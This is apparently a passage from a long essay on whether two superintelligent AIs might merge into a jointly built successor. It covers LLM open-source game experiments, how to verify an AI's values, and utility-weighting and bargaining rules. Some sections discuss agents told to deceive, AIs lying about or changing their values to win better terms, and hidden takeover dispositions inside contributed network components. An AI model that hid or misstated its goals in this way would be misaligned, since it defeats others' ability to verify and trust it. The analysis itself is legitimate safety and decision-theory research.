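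Language models can now read and write such programs, so researchers can test whether programs still cooperate outside hand-built examples. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the class names were uninformative and 84 percent when every name in the code was meaningless.

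Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote programs that played a game of ten moves. From the second round on, agents could first read their opponent's previous program. Some agents had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game about collecting coins on a grid.

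The deceptive agents were the only ones that often wrote programs designed mainly to mislead, but they did not do much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which the more successful types spread, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could be stable in the prisoner's dilemma, while the plain payoff maximizers took over in the coin game. The programs relied on reading the opponent's code mostly in the first round, after which agents adapted to what they had already seen. A and B could not learn this way, because they would merge only once. An error rate of 12 percent would be far too high for them, though they would also be vastly better at reading code than the models of 2025.

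Glass replaced programs with short documents in plain language, and framed the game as a first contact between unequal civilizations. One side has 60 units and, after reading the other's document, can either split them equally or keep them all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided which choice the first side's strategy implied. Each of the nine strategies played against every strategy, including itself, in both roles. The highest score, 59.1, went to a strategy that shares with exactly those that would share with it. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. Two other models agreed with at least 78 of the 81 decisions.

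This is encouraging for conditional cooperation, but the design removes most of the commitment problem. A player can't write one document and act on another, because the model carries out whatever the document states. The model also settles circular cases, in which two strategies each share only with those that would share with them. Both sharing and both taking are consistent outcomes in these cases, and the model's rulings favored sharing. Glass attributes that result to the judge and not to the strategies, and A and B would have no such judge.

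### Can anyone read the values in a mind?

Verifying a deal is easier if an AI's goal is a formula that others can inspect. In 2025 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had recently left OpenAI, questioned whether merging is possible without such a formula. In his view, a merged agent that serves two parties usually means that one party holds all the power and promises to respect the other's interests. That party then has little reason to keep its promise. People and countries therefore tend to each keep some power, even if that makes their joint decisions less consistent.

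Dai answered that joint construction avoids this, because the power goes to a new AI that both sides have inspected. Ngo replied that joint construction works only if the source code contains an explicit utility function. If an AI is a neural network that nobody can interpret, observers who watch it being copied into a new machine can tell where it came from but not what it will do.

The objection applies to some checks more than others. B mainly needs to know that the successor contains B's goal at the agreed weight, and nothing that will override it. B has less need to confirm that the paperclip part matches A's true goal, since A has every reason to get that right. If A can state its goal in a form that B can read, the two could write the successor's goal from scratch. But if A doesn't understand its own values well enough to do that, it has to contribute a piece of its own network. B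 would then have to accept a component that it can't read and that might contain a disposition to take over.

Dai had answered a similar objection in 2019, arguing that AIs may not need to turn their values into a formula if they can isolate the parts of their networks that encode those values. The successor could then maximize a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. He argued that AIs unable to separate their values from the rest of their minds would be outcompeted by others that were almost as intelligent but could do so, because those others would gain an advantage from merging. In an answer to the forum question *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, Dai added that AIs that improve themselves will probably end up with explicit values, because such values are less likely to drift and harder for others to manipulate.

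The argument from competition is more convincing for many AIs on one planet than for two civilizations that have never met. A may never have had rivals to merge with, and so may never have been under pressure to become readable. The argument from self-improvement doesn't depend on rivals, since A would want to be sure that its own successors shared its goal. But methods that let A understand itself might not convince B, which has to allow that A might be faking the explanation.

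Ngo also pointed out that an AI could lie about its values, or even change them, to get a better deal. Dai suggested that the other side could examine records of the AI's training, or use simulations to reconstruct its real goal. Ngo doubted that this would work between equals, because as AIs get better at detecting deception they also get better at deceiving. An AI's behaviour when it was less capable is some evidence of its values, but the other side would struggle to tell a sincere later change from a learned ability to hide an unwelcome goal.

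If the civilizations are far apart, most of those records would come from A itself. B would have one independent source, the light that left A's territory long ago, which A can no longer alter. But whatever its final goal, a young civilization has reason to gather energy and expand, so its early history may reveal little about that goal.

Ngo concluded that if B can work out A's values, it doesn't need joint construction, and if it can't, his objection stands. The first claim seems too strong, because B could know for certain that A wants only paperclips and still have no assurance that A would keep its word after B disarmed. The second is harder to answer. Another participant in the discussion thought that AIs might develop ways to reveal their internals verifiably, on condition that the other side did the same. The participant compared this to a Cold War arrangement, attributed to a book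 by the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place. If a flock of geese set off the warning radars, the spies could report that no attack was under way. Each side accepted some spying so that the other could confirm it was not attacking. A and B would have the same motive, but they would have to reveal much more of their internals.

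### Distance

A message from the Milky Way to the Andromeda galaxy takes about 2.5 million years, and a reply takes just as long. If A and B transferred their resources in ten batches and waited for confirmation from the other galaxy after each, the transfer would take about 50 million years. Smaller batches are safer but take longer, which gives the balance of strength more time to shift. Civilizations on the scale that Hanson and colleagues describe would cover far larger regions.

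A and B could build the successor at their border and let copies of it take over one region after another, with inspectors from both sides present in each. But the inspectors would have to travel to the far side of A's territory, and A could arm that region or hide reserves there before they arrived.

In the 2009 discussion, one participant objected that the speed of light might make it impractical to merge into a single machine, and suggested rebuilding each AI on its own hardware, essentially unchanged except for a protocol that makes its agreements binding. Dai acknowledged that he was simply assuming the necessary technology would exist, but preferred the single machine because it is easier to see how the transfer could be free of risk. Across millions of light-years, rebuilding each side in place looks more practical, although every site would still need inspectors. It would also leave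 two agents with separate goals and an enforceable treaty, rather than one merged agent.

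## What goal would the merged agent pursue?

Even if A and B both trusted the construction site, they would still have to agree on what goal to build into their successor. Dai's first proposal was a weighted sum of the two utility functions, and most later discussions of mergers also start there. The main reason is a theorem from social choice theory.

### Why a weighted sum is the standard answer

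In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi considered a group that, like each of its members, ranks lotteries by expected utility. He proved that if the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, its utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. If the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one member does and no member has the opposite preference, all the weights are positive.

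Other goals can seem fairer but lead the successor to refuse gambles that both A and B want it to take. For example, A and B could give it a utility function equal to the smaller of paperclip units divided by 60 and thumbtack units divided by 40. With 100 units, it would do best by using 60 for paperclips and 40 for thumbtacks. But it might instead be offered a gamble that yields 101 units, all for paperclips with probability 0.6 and all for thumbtacks with probability 0.4. A would expect 60.6 units and B 40.4, so both would want it to accept. It would refuse, because either outcome leaves one goal with nothing and so has a utility of 0.

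Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, uses a geometric argument that doesn't assume the successor maximizes anything. Each policy the successor could follow, meaning a complete plan for what to do in every situation, can be plotted as a point on a graph with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. Critch assumes that the successor can draw a random number before it does anything else and use it to choose once and for all between two policies. Choosing each with probability one half gives the point halfway between the two policies' points, and other odds give the other points on the line between them. The set of attainable points is therefore convex, meaning it has no dents or holes.

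Because the set has no dents, a straight line can touch it at any point on the Pareto frontier with the whole set on one side. The slope of the line gives the weights. The sum of w<sub>A</sub> times A's utility and w<sub>B</sub> times B's utility is constant along the line and no higher anywhere in the set, so the point where the line touches the set maximizes that sum.

The lotteries matter here because, without them, a Pareto-optimal division might not maximize any weighted sum of the parties' utilities. If each party's utility were the square of the units it received, a 50-50 division of 100 units would give each party a utility of 2,500. If only plain divisions were allowed, this would be Pareto optimal, since moving any unit would hurt one of the parties. But with weights that add up to 1, the 50-50 division always scores 2,500, while giving everything to the party with the larger weight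 scores at least 5,000. A fair lottery for all 100 units gives each party an expected utility of 5,000, so the 50-50 division is no longer Pareto optimal once lotteries are allowed.

Neither argument determines what the weights should be.

### Why weights of 0.6 and 0.4 need not give a 60-40 mix

The obvious way to get Alexander's 60-40 mix is to give A's utility function a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4. The successor's output then depends on how much each party values an extra unit when it already has many.

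If both goals are linear, the hundredth unit is worth as much as the first. Each unit adds 0.6 to the successor's score as paperclips and 0.4 as thumbtacks, so it turns all 100 into paperclips. B would refuse this merger, since war is worth 32 units to it. Any other unequal weights also give everything to one side. With equal weights, every division scores 50, so the successor has no reason to prefer 60-40 to 100-0. A tiny difference in how hard the two products are to make could change which division it chooses.

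If each party's utility is the square root of the units it receives, each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. If A receives x of the 100 units, the successor maximizes 0.6√x + 0.4√(100 − x). The maximum occurs when the ratio of A's share to B's is the square of the ratio of their weights, or (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, so A gets about 69 units and B about 31.

With logarithmic utilities, the successor maximizes 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(100 − x), where x is how many of the 100 units go to paperclips and the rest go to thumbtacks. One more unit adds about 0.6/x if it goes to paperclips and 0.4/(100 − x) if it goes to thumbtacks. These amounts are equal when x is 60, so the 60/40 split matches the weights. If both utility functions have the same form, only logarithmic ones make the shares equal the weights for every pair of weights and every total.

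| Each party's utility | Mix from weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | Weights that give a 60-40 mix |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 to 0 | None reliably (equal weights leave every mix tied) |
| Square root | About 69 to 31 | About 0.55 and 0.45 |
| Logarithmic | 60 to 40 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

The logarithmic case is a strange one to rely on. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an AI with this utility function would accept even one unit to avoid a tiny risk of getting nothing. A 60-40 split was supposed to reflect the odds in a war, but neither AI could credibly threaten war over its share. Adding one unit before taking the logarithm removes the infinity, but A would still settle for about 13 units and B for about 5 rather than fight.

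The weights also depend on the scale of each utility function. Multiplying all of B's utilities by 1,000 would not change B's own choices, but in the weighted sum it would have the same effect as multiplying B's weight by 1,000.

Linear goals cause less trouble when resources differ. Suppose 60 of the 100 units are a metal that yields 1 unit of paperclips or 0.8 of thumbtacks per unit, and the other 40 are a metal that yields 0.8 of paperclips or 1 of thumbtacks. A successor with equal weights then has a definite preference for using each metal for the product it suits, which makes 60 units of paperclips and 40 of thumbtacks. It would do the same with any weight for A between about 0.44 and 0.56, because the frontier on the graph has a corner at this mix, and the ruler can rest against a corner at many different angles. But with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it would still turn both metals into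 paperclips.

### A lottery over the weights

When the frontier is a straight line, A and B could choose the weights at random. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of AI mergers proposed that the two sides bargain to agree on a probability distribution over weights, then draw from it once. Linear A and B could agree to give all the weight to A's goal with probability 0.6 and to B's with probability 0.4. A would expect 60 units and B 40, which both prefer to war.

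This also helps with the case that made Dai doubt his own proposal. In that case, two AIs could agree only on a coin flip between their goals, but a standard maximizer never prefers a coin flip to the better of its two outcomes. The AIs could hand over their resources, flip a coin they both trust, and only then set the successor's goal. Because the flip would be over before the successor had a goal, it could be an ordinary maximizer of one utility function and would never have to prefer a coin flip.

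The lottery leaves one side with nothing. By its own standards, that side does as well accepting the lottery as it would with a guaranteed share, since a linear maximizer values a 40 percent chance of 100 units exactly as much as a guaranteed 40. People who find the outcome unacceptable are probably imagining a party with diminishing returns. Two such parties would have a curved frontier, so suitable weights could give them a definite mix without a lottery.

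The loser's incentive to renege is a more serious problem. If A and B make the draw before they transfer their resources, the loser can still fight. If they make it afterwards, both have given everything to a machine that has no goal yet, and a side that could rig the draw would get all 100 units. To prevent rigging, they could base the draw on two secret numbers, one from each side, both sealed before either is opened, so that neither side controls the result alone.

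They could also hold many small lotteries. If the successor covered 10,000 equal regions and drew separately for each, A's share would almost certainly fall between 58.5 and 61.5 percent. Both sides would get something, and neither would have much reason to start a war over losing one draw. But each region would then serve only one of the two goals, much as if A and B had divided the territory between them.

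### Does a merger need room for fairness?

Ngo sees these difficulties as evidence that the weighted sum is the wrong model. In his 2025 example, Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and their utilities are linear in the amount they get. A merged agent that maximized a weighted sum would give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or not care who got it. If they tossed a coin to choose between the first two, the agent would favor the winner indefinitely. Alice and Bob might want their joint agent to value fairness between them, but a weighted average of their existing goals can't add that value. The merged agent also wouldn't protect Alice's interests separately from Bob's.

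Ngo considers this especially risky when the parties can't foresee every choice the merged agent will face, which he expects in all realistic cases. In the two-metal example, A and B might agree on equal weights because these produced a 60-40 mix. If the successor later discovered a process that made 30 percent more paperclips from either metal, the second metal would yield 1.04 units of paperclips or 1 unit of thumbtacks. So the successor would stop making thumbtacks, and B would no longer exist to object.

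Ngo's alternative, coalitional agency, treats an agent as a coalition of subagents that cooperate and compete. The subagents keep some control over decisions through a procedure that each has an incentive to follow. The simplest example is "I cut, you choose". Ngo proposes this partly because a weighted sum of utilities would reward subagents for lying about theirs. He wants the subagents to bargain over the procedure because it can also handle problems that nobody thought of during the bargaining. He suggests markets for combining their predictions, auctions for the right to carry out a plan, and voting for values.

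With the two metals, this rule works well if A knows what B wants. All the metal together would make 88 units of thumbtacks, so A has to offer B at least half of that, or 44. A can give B all 40 units of the second metal and 5 of the first, which are worth 40 + 4 = 44 to B. A keeps the other 55 units of the first metal, which is better for paperclips. If A knew nothing about B's goal, it might split both metals evenly to be safe. B would still get 44, but A would get only 46.

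The main reply to Ngo is based on that loss. Any procedure Alice and Bob adopt gives them some pair of expected utilities. If the pair falls short of the Pareto frontier, another merger would give both of them more, and they should choose that one. If the pair is on the frontier, the procedure behaves as if it maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. The critic left the choice of point on the frontier to bargaining, and accepted a coin flip where the frontier is flat. But he expected realistic agents to care about more than one kind of cake, which would make the frontier curved and the coin unnecessary.

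Trade can make a curved frontier straight again. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives an example with 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. Dividing the tokens equally wastes almost half a billion dollars. A better deal is for Bob to take them all and pay Alice part of the proceeds. If both parties value money linearly and can afford any payment they might need to make, the frontier becomes a straight line. The linear case may therefore be more common than one would expect from silly goals like paperclips, although A and B would have to make payments in something they both value linearly.

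Another critic thought Ngo hadn't taken linear utility seriously. If Alice's utility is linear, she should be glad to get slightly more than twice the cake in half of all possible worlds and nothing in the rest. Ngo replied that such deals fail if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal, and that members who would not trust a single ruler may reasonably accept some inefficiency.

The dispute therefore depends largely on what A and B can build. If they can jointly build an agent that follows any policy they choose, they have no reason to accept a policy below the frontier. If they can't verify or foresee enough to do that, a procedure that wastes a few units could be better for B than a weighted sum that might leave it with none.

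Ngo has since worked on a mathematical version with Lee and Kondor. Their paper, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represents each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and measures its welfare by the logarithm of a probability. It proves that averaging the members' distributions can never make every member strictly better off. Multiplying the probabilities together, each raised to the power of its member's weight, can do so if there are at least three possible outcomes. Taking logarithms turns this weighted product into a weighted sum, so if the logarithm of an outcome's probability counts as its utility, the method that succeeds is close to Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities.

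In the 2025 discussion, Dai worried that if agents with explicit utility functions can merge into winning coalitions, other agents, including humans, have an incentive to adopt explicit utility functions before they understand what they want. Ngo thought that having a goal others can read matters more for merging than having a utility function. He compared companies, which merge fairly easily because they come close to having one simple goal, with countries, whose interests are much harder to state. If he is right, a successor might combine simplified versions of its makers' values.

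### Giving up the independence axiom

Scott Garrabrant, who researches the theory of rational agents, rejects the independence axiom, one of the axioms behind expected utility. The axiom requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is combined with the same chance of some third outcome. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer an even chance of tea or cake to an even chance of coffee or cake.

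Garrabrant's counterexample is a married couple, also called Alice and Bob. Alice wants to move to Atlanta. Bob wants to move to Boston, and feels more strongly about it, so given only these options they would choose Boston. But Bob also has an 80 percent chance of a job offer in California, which he would much prefer to either city. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't, because Bob has already had a good chance of getting what he wants. The chance of California reverses their choice between Atlanta and Boston, which the independence axiom forbids.

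The couple can still be maximizing a weighted sum each time. Suppose Alice values Atlanta at 3 and the other places at 0, while Bob values Atlanta at 0, Boston at 5 and California at 10. Equal weights favor Boston over Atlanta. The plan with California requires Alice's weight to be between about 0.63 and 0.77. Adding the chance of California changes what is fair between them, and so changes the weights. If A and B bargained once over a complete policy, they could likewise choose fair weights, and the successor could then keep those weights fixed.

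*Geometric UDT* applies a similar idea to an AI that is unsure what humans value. In its example, puppies and rainbows are equally likely to be the right goal, and whichever is right, humans want it in every possible world. Rainbows are slightly easier to make, so a policy of making only rainbows scores 100, only puppies scores 90, and matching each world to its own goal scores 95. The AI therefore makes only rainbows, even if it could learn that humans want puppies. The paper proposes choosing the policy by Nash bargaining between the two hypotheses instead. The resulting policy is Pareto optimal, so it still maximizes expected utility, but it replaces the AI's original probabilities with ones that treat each hypothesis fairly.

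The usual defense of independence is that others can exploit an agent that violates it. Once the California offer has failed, a trader could ask Alice and Bob for a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston, which they would prefer if California had never been a possibility. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse and keep to their plan. *On The Independence Axiom* makes the general point with the economist Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must satisfy independence if it always follows through on its plans and considers only what is still possible at each step. An agent that keeps its plans but lets past possibilities influence them can violate independence without being exploitable. The theorist Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. People find it difficult, but A and B could build it into their successor.

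People doubted the independence axiom long before the debate about mergers. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* explains the standard objection, which is that the axiom conflicts with some preferences that seem rational. Many people would choose a guaranteed million over a gamble with a higher average payoff and a small risk of nothing, yet choose the bigger prize when both options are unlikely to pay out.

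An objection more specific to the couple is that Bob could compensate Alice if the offer failed, and both might prefer that to giving up Boston. Garrabrant assumed they had no efficient way to do this. A and B usually would have one, since they can transfer almost any number of units.

### When the two sides believe different things

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the parties agree on the probabilities. If they don't, the merger can go wrong. In Dai's locked safe example, a successor that averaged the two AIs' conflicting beliefs about the combination would have left the safe shut.

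In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) work out what a Pareto optimal successor would do instead. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

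No fixed weights can achieve this. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot gives Bob the whole cake, whatever its color. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it splits the cake, and above 2/3 it gives everything to Alice. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two choices tie, but even if the robot breaks the tie by color, one person can expect at most 20. Both can expect 27 only if the weights change when the robot sees the cake's color.

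Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto optimal only if it follows a particular rule for changing them. At each step, the successor chooses the action that maximizes

w<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>A</sub>(observations) × E<sub>A</sub>[U<sub>A</sub>] + w<sub>B</sub> × P<sub>B</sub>(observations) × E<sub>B</sub>[U<sub>B</sub>]

w<sub>A</sub> is A's starting weight, and P<sub>A</sub>(observations) is the probability that A's original beliefs gave to everything the successor has observed so far, given the successor's past actions. E<sub>A</sub>[U<sub>A</sub>] is A's expected utility from the action, calculated using A's beliefs updated on those observations. The terms for B work the same way. Each new observation therefore multiplies a party's weight by the probability that the party's beliefs gave to that observation. Filan (2020), who interviewed Critch about the result, describes the successor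 as favoring the preferences of whoever had the more accurate beliefs.

With equal starting weights, a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90 percent of the total weight, which is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake.

The proof builds on the ruler argument. Any Pareto optimal policy maximizes w<sub>A</sub> times A's expected utility plus w<sub>B</sub> times B's, with each party using its own beliefs. This is the same problem as serving one client when a hidden coin, weighted w<sub>A</sub> to w<sub>B</sub>, has decided whose picture of the world and whose goal are real, A's or B's. As evidence comes in, the successor uses the ordinary rules of probability to update its estimate of how the coin landed, and the updated probabilities become the new weights. If A and B have the same beliefs, the evidence never favors either side, so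 the weights stay fixed and the result is Harsanyi's formula as a special case.

A successor that followed the rule would try both combinations on Dai's safe and give the contents to whichever AI had guessed correctly. Each AI, by its own beliefs, expects to receive 2.7 in return for giving up 2, so neither has a reason to refuse the merger.

Desai, Critch and Russell later built a simple agent with shifting weights and tested it in a simple environment (*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*). *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* interprets the rule as a series of bets in which the parties stake their weights.

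Those stakes can be very large. If A started with a weight of 0.6 and B with 0.4, and A assigned a probability of 0.5 to the event that occurred at each step while B assigned it 0.6, B's weight would overtake A's at the third step. After ten steps, A's weight would be about 0.2. With linear goals and identical resources, the successor would switch every remaining unit from paperclips to thumbtacks at the third step. Two civilizations could therefore agree on starting weights and still be badly wrong about which goal would dominate.

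Such bets also benefit both parties only according to their own beliefs. An observer who thought red and green equally likely would expect the bet to give Alice and Bob 15 each, less than the 20 they would get from splitting the cake. Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Superintelligences that had shared all their information might have little left to bet on, unless they began with different assumptions about what is likely before seeing any evidence.

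One reply to Critch's result is that an agent's beliefs can be redescribed as how much it cares about each possible outcome. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of war between rational agents gave the example of a coin toss. Someone who thinks heads is nine times as likely as tails makes the same choices as someone who thinks the two are equally likely but cares nine times as much about what happens if the coin lands heads.

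In the cake example, this lets the weights stay fixed. The robot treats the two colors as equally likely, multiplies Alice's utilities by 1.8 if the cake is red and by 0.2 if it is green, and does the reverse for Bob. With equal weights and a red cake, giving Alice the whole cake scores 54, splitting it scores 36 + 4 = 40, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 6. Alice gets the cake, and both again expect 0.5 × 54 = 27. The method has trouble only with events that one party considers impossible, and in those cases the other party can have everything, because the first party expects to lose nothing by agreeing to this.

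The shifting weights and the recast utilities therefore describe the same robot, but they differ in how the parties would see the result afterwards. If the cake turned out green, Alice would conclude that she had been wrong and wish she had agreed to a split, not that she had never cared much about worlds with green cakes. Critch and Russell note that their kind of contract works only if the parties are still willing to uphold it after its bets are settled. A complete merger would avoid this problem, because neither A nor B would still exist to back out.

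## How would the weights be set?

A and B can't simply agree to count equally, because their utilities have no common scale, and rescaling one side's utilities affects the sum in the same way as changing its weight. Suppose each side's utility is the square root of the units it receives, and the successor maximizes their equally weighted sum. It divides the 100 units evenly. If B multiplied all its utilities by ten, the successor would give B 99 units and A 1.

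### Putting both goals on one scale

The simplest remedy sets each party's worst attainable outcome to 0 and its best to 1. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reported on a project there to find a single method for settling negotiations or merging moral theories. Adding up weighted utilities seemed right, but every way of setting the weights had faults. Although Armstrong called scaling from 0 to 1 very silly, it had more good properties than the other methods.

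In the paperclip example, this scaling gives equal weights. With square-root utilities, each goal gets 50 units, whatever each side's chance of winning a war. If A had a 0.6 chance of winning, it would accept this split, because it would value war the same as a guaranteed 29 units. If its chance were 0.9, it would value war the same as a guaranteed 65 units and would refuse.

Armstrong's example was a slug that owns at most one leaf and meets the New Republic, the galaxy-wide state from Star Wars. If both goals are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a sizeable part of the galaxy's production goes to the slug. The Republic would not accept that, and Armstrong also doubted that it would be fair, since the Republic's preferences already combine those of countless individuals.

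Another method scales each utility function by how much its values vary across the possible outcomes. Under strong assumptions about ignorance, this gives every party the same chance of changing the result. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which is about cooperation between agents that never interact, gives an example where this method fails. If each of two players takes the action it likes best, both get 0. Their utilities vary by the same amount, so the method weights them equally. The outcome with the highest sum then gives one player −1 and the other 3, so the first player would do better to stay out of the deal.

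Armstrong proposed a scale that takes power into account. A party's utility is 0 if there is no deal and 1 if it controls the other party's decisions as well as its own. Controlling the slug would gain the Republic one leaf at most. The scale counts that leaf as a full point, so the Republic's other preferences get an enormous weight. The slug would gain a whole galaxy's worth of leaves from controlling the Republic, and the scale shrinks that gain to one point, so the slug's preferences get hardly any weight.

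The proposal fails badly when A and B have linear utilities. Full control would raise A from 48 units to 100, a gain of 52, and B from 32 to 100, a gain of 68. Each unit therefore counts for 1/52 if made into paperclips and 1/68 if made into thumbtacks, so the successor makes only paperclips, and B would do better to fight.

Dai raised this problem in the discussion of Armstrong's post. If two parties with linear utilities own almost the same amount, the slightly richer one gets everything. Another participant added that the richer party would then refuse a gift that benefited both but put its rival ahead. Armstrong replied that the linear case is unusual, and that a party that doesn't know whom it will meet should expect to gain more from the rule's good deals than it loses from the bad ones. Dai gave the counterexample of a party that is equally likely to meet someone slightly richer, and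 lose everything, or someone with almost nothing, and gain very little. Armstrong agreed that a party with that much information would prefer a different rule. He also suggested limiting the rule to deals that leave nobody worse off. In the example of A and B, that would give A 68 units and B 32, so B would gain nothing from peace.

### Choosing the division first

These methods set the weights first and accept whatever division follows, but a party might rather fight than accept that division. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* instead recommends first choosing a division that every party prefers to no deal, then working out which weights lead to it.

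Alexander suggests dividing the units in proportion to the odds of victory, which gives A 60 and B 40. The best-known alternative is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It is the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which here is war. With linear utilities, the product is (x − 48) × (68 − x), where x is A's units. It is highest when A gets 58 units and B gets 42, a gain of 10 units each over war. With square-root utilities, the division is about 59 to 41.

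Using the product removes the problem of scale. If B multiplied its utilities by ten, the product would be ten times as large for every division, so the same division would still have the largest product.

The slope of the Pareto frontier at the chosen division gives the weights. In the square-root case, one more unit would add about 0.065 to A's utility or 0.078 to B's. The successor will stop at this division only if those two gains are equal after weighting, so A's weight has to be 1.2 times B's, or about 0.55 to 0.45. If B had stated its utilities on a scale ten times as large, its weight relative to A's would be ten times smaller, and the division would be the same. With linear utilities, the calculation gives equal weights, so every division scores the same. A and B would then have to hold a lottery in which A's goal had a 58 percent chance of being chosen, or write the 58-42 division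 into the successor's goal separately.

Nash derived his solution from four axioms, meaning conditions that any acceptable rule should meet. The result must be Pareto optimal. It must not depend on the scale of anyone's utilities or on how the parties are labeled. It also must not change when options the parties would not have chosen are removed, a condition economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash's solution is the only one that meets all four conditions.

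In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the last axiom with monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up with less if its best possible outcome improves and nothing else gets worse. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. In the linear example, the most either AI can gain without driving the other to war is 20 units. Each gets half of that, so the division is again 58 to 42. As *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* notes, the two solutions are always the same when the parties can pay each other in something that both value linearly and have enough of.

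The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differ when one side loses some of its better options. Suppose an outside obstacle rules out any deal that gives B more than 45 units but leaves the value of war unchanged. The Nash solution is still 58 to 42, because the two sides wouldn't have chosen the excluded deals anyway. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about 60 to 40, because the most B could gain over war falls from 20 units to 13.

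| Rule | Linear utilities | Square-root utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights after scaling from 0 to 1 | Every division ties | 50 to 50 |
| Armstrong's proposal | 100 to 0 | About 66 to 34 |
| Odds of victory | 60 to 40 | 60 to 40 |
| Nash | 58 to 42 | About 59 to 41 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 58 to 42 | About 59 to 41 |

The last three rules give similar answers partly because this war is not very destructive. If war destroyed 90 of the 100 units, fighting would be worth only 6 units to A and 4 to B. Nash's solution would then give A 51 units and B 49, while division by the odds would still give them 60 and 40. So the more destructive a war would be, the more the choice of rule matters, and the more both sides lose if they can't agree on one.

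### Why neither side has to accept a particular rule

A would prefer division by the odds, and B would prefer Nash's solution. Both rules give each party its war payoff, but they divide the 20 units that peace saves differently. Nash's solution splits them equally, and the odds rule splits them 60 to 40. B can object that its weakness has already lowered its disagreement point to 32 units, from the 40 it would have at even odds, and that the odds rule penalizes it a second time. A can reply that it never agreed to the axiom about labels, which requires equal treatment of the strong and the weak. Economists have a version of Nash's solution without that axiom, in which each party's gain has an exponent that measures its bargaining power. With exponents of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, A gets 60 units and B gets 40.

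The other axioms are also open to dispute. If the obstacle took away B's best deals, A could reject the independence of irrelevant alternatives because B would have less to offer in bargaining. Extreme options are useful even when nobody expects to choose them, since each side can offer to drop its own if the other does the same.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example in which three parties, two of which share a goal, divide 1 extra point of utility. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives half a point to each goal. The paper objects to this split because two parties hold the shared goal. Nash's solution would give the shared goal two thirds. But then A could split itself into two agents, each with a veto, and claim two thirds of the 20 units that peace saves. B would have good reason to insist that the two agents count as one.

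The economist Nalebuff (2019) observed this kind of disagreement in business. Negotiators can compare what each side gains over having no deal, or what each gives up relative to its ideal deal, and when the two comparisons give different answers, each side picks the one that favors it. In one negotiation he took part in, his side had to agree on how to share $5 million in savings with a partner 2,000 times its size. An equal split would have given the smaller side $2.5 million, and a split in proportion to size about $2,500. Nalebuff also cites 1986 work by Eric van Damme in which a procedure for resolving disputes over rules leads to Nash's solution, though a party that loses by the procedure can reject the procedure too.

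Another way to choose a rule is by how much it encourages both sides to arm. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, model two countries that each turn part of their resources into weapons before they negotiate. If they expect war, each puts a quarter of their combined resources into weapons, so half of the total is gone before the fighting starts. They usually arm less if they expect a settlement, but weapons still improve their bargaining position. When trade would bring only small gains, equalizing what each country gives up relative to its ideal deal is the best of three rules for both, because it depends least on what war would bring. When trade would bring large gains, at least one rule lets both countries disarm completely, but under Nash's solution they always keep some weapons.

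If A or B raises its chance of victory by one percentage point, it gains 1 unit under Alexander's odds rule and 0.8 under Nash's solution, so the odds rule gives both sides more reason to arm. Civilizations that could agree on a rule long before they met might prefer Nash's solution for that reason. But by the time A and B meet, they have already built their weapons, and the stronger side has no reason to give up its advantage.

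If no argument settles which rule to use, A and B might still converge on one because it stands out. Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests Nash's solution for this role, because it follows from a few plausible axioms that other intelligent agents would probably also discover. But the odds rule is even easier to state, so A would argue that it stands out more.

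### The ROSE value

In 2022, Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, looked for a rule so neutral that aliens would probably invent it too. Diffractor called this property "chaa" instead of "fairness" to keep human intuitions about fairness out of the search.

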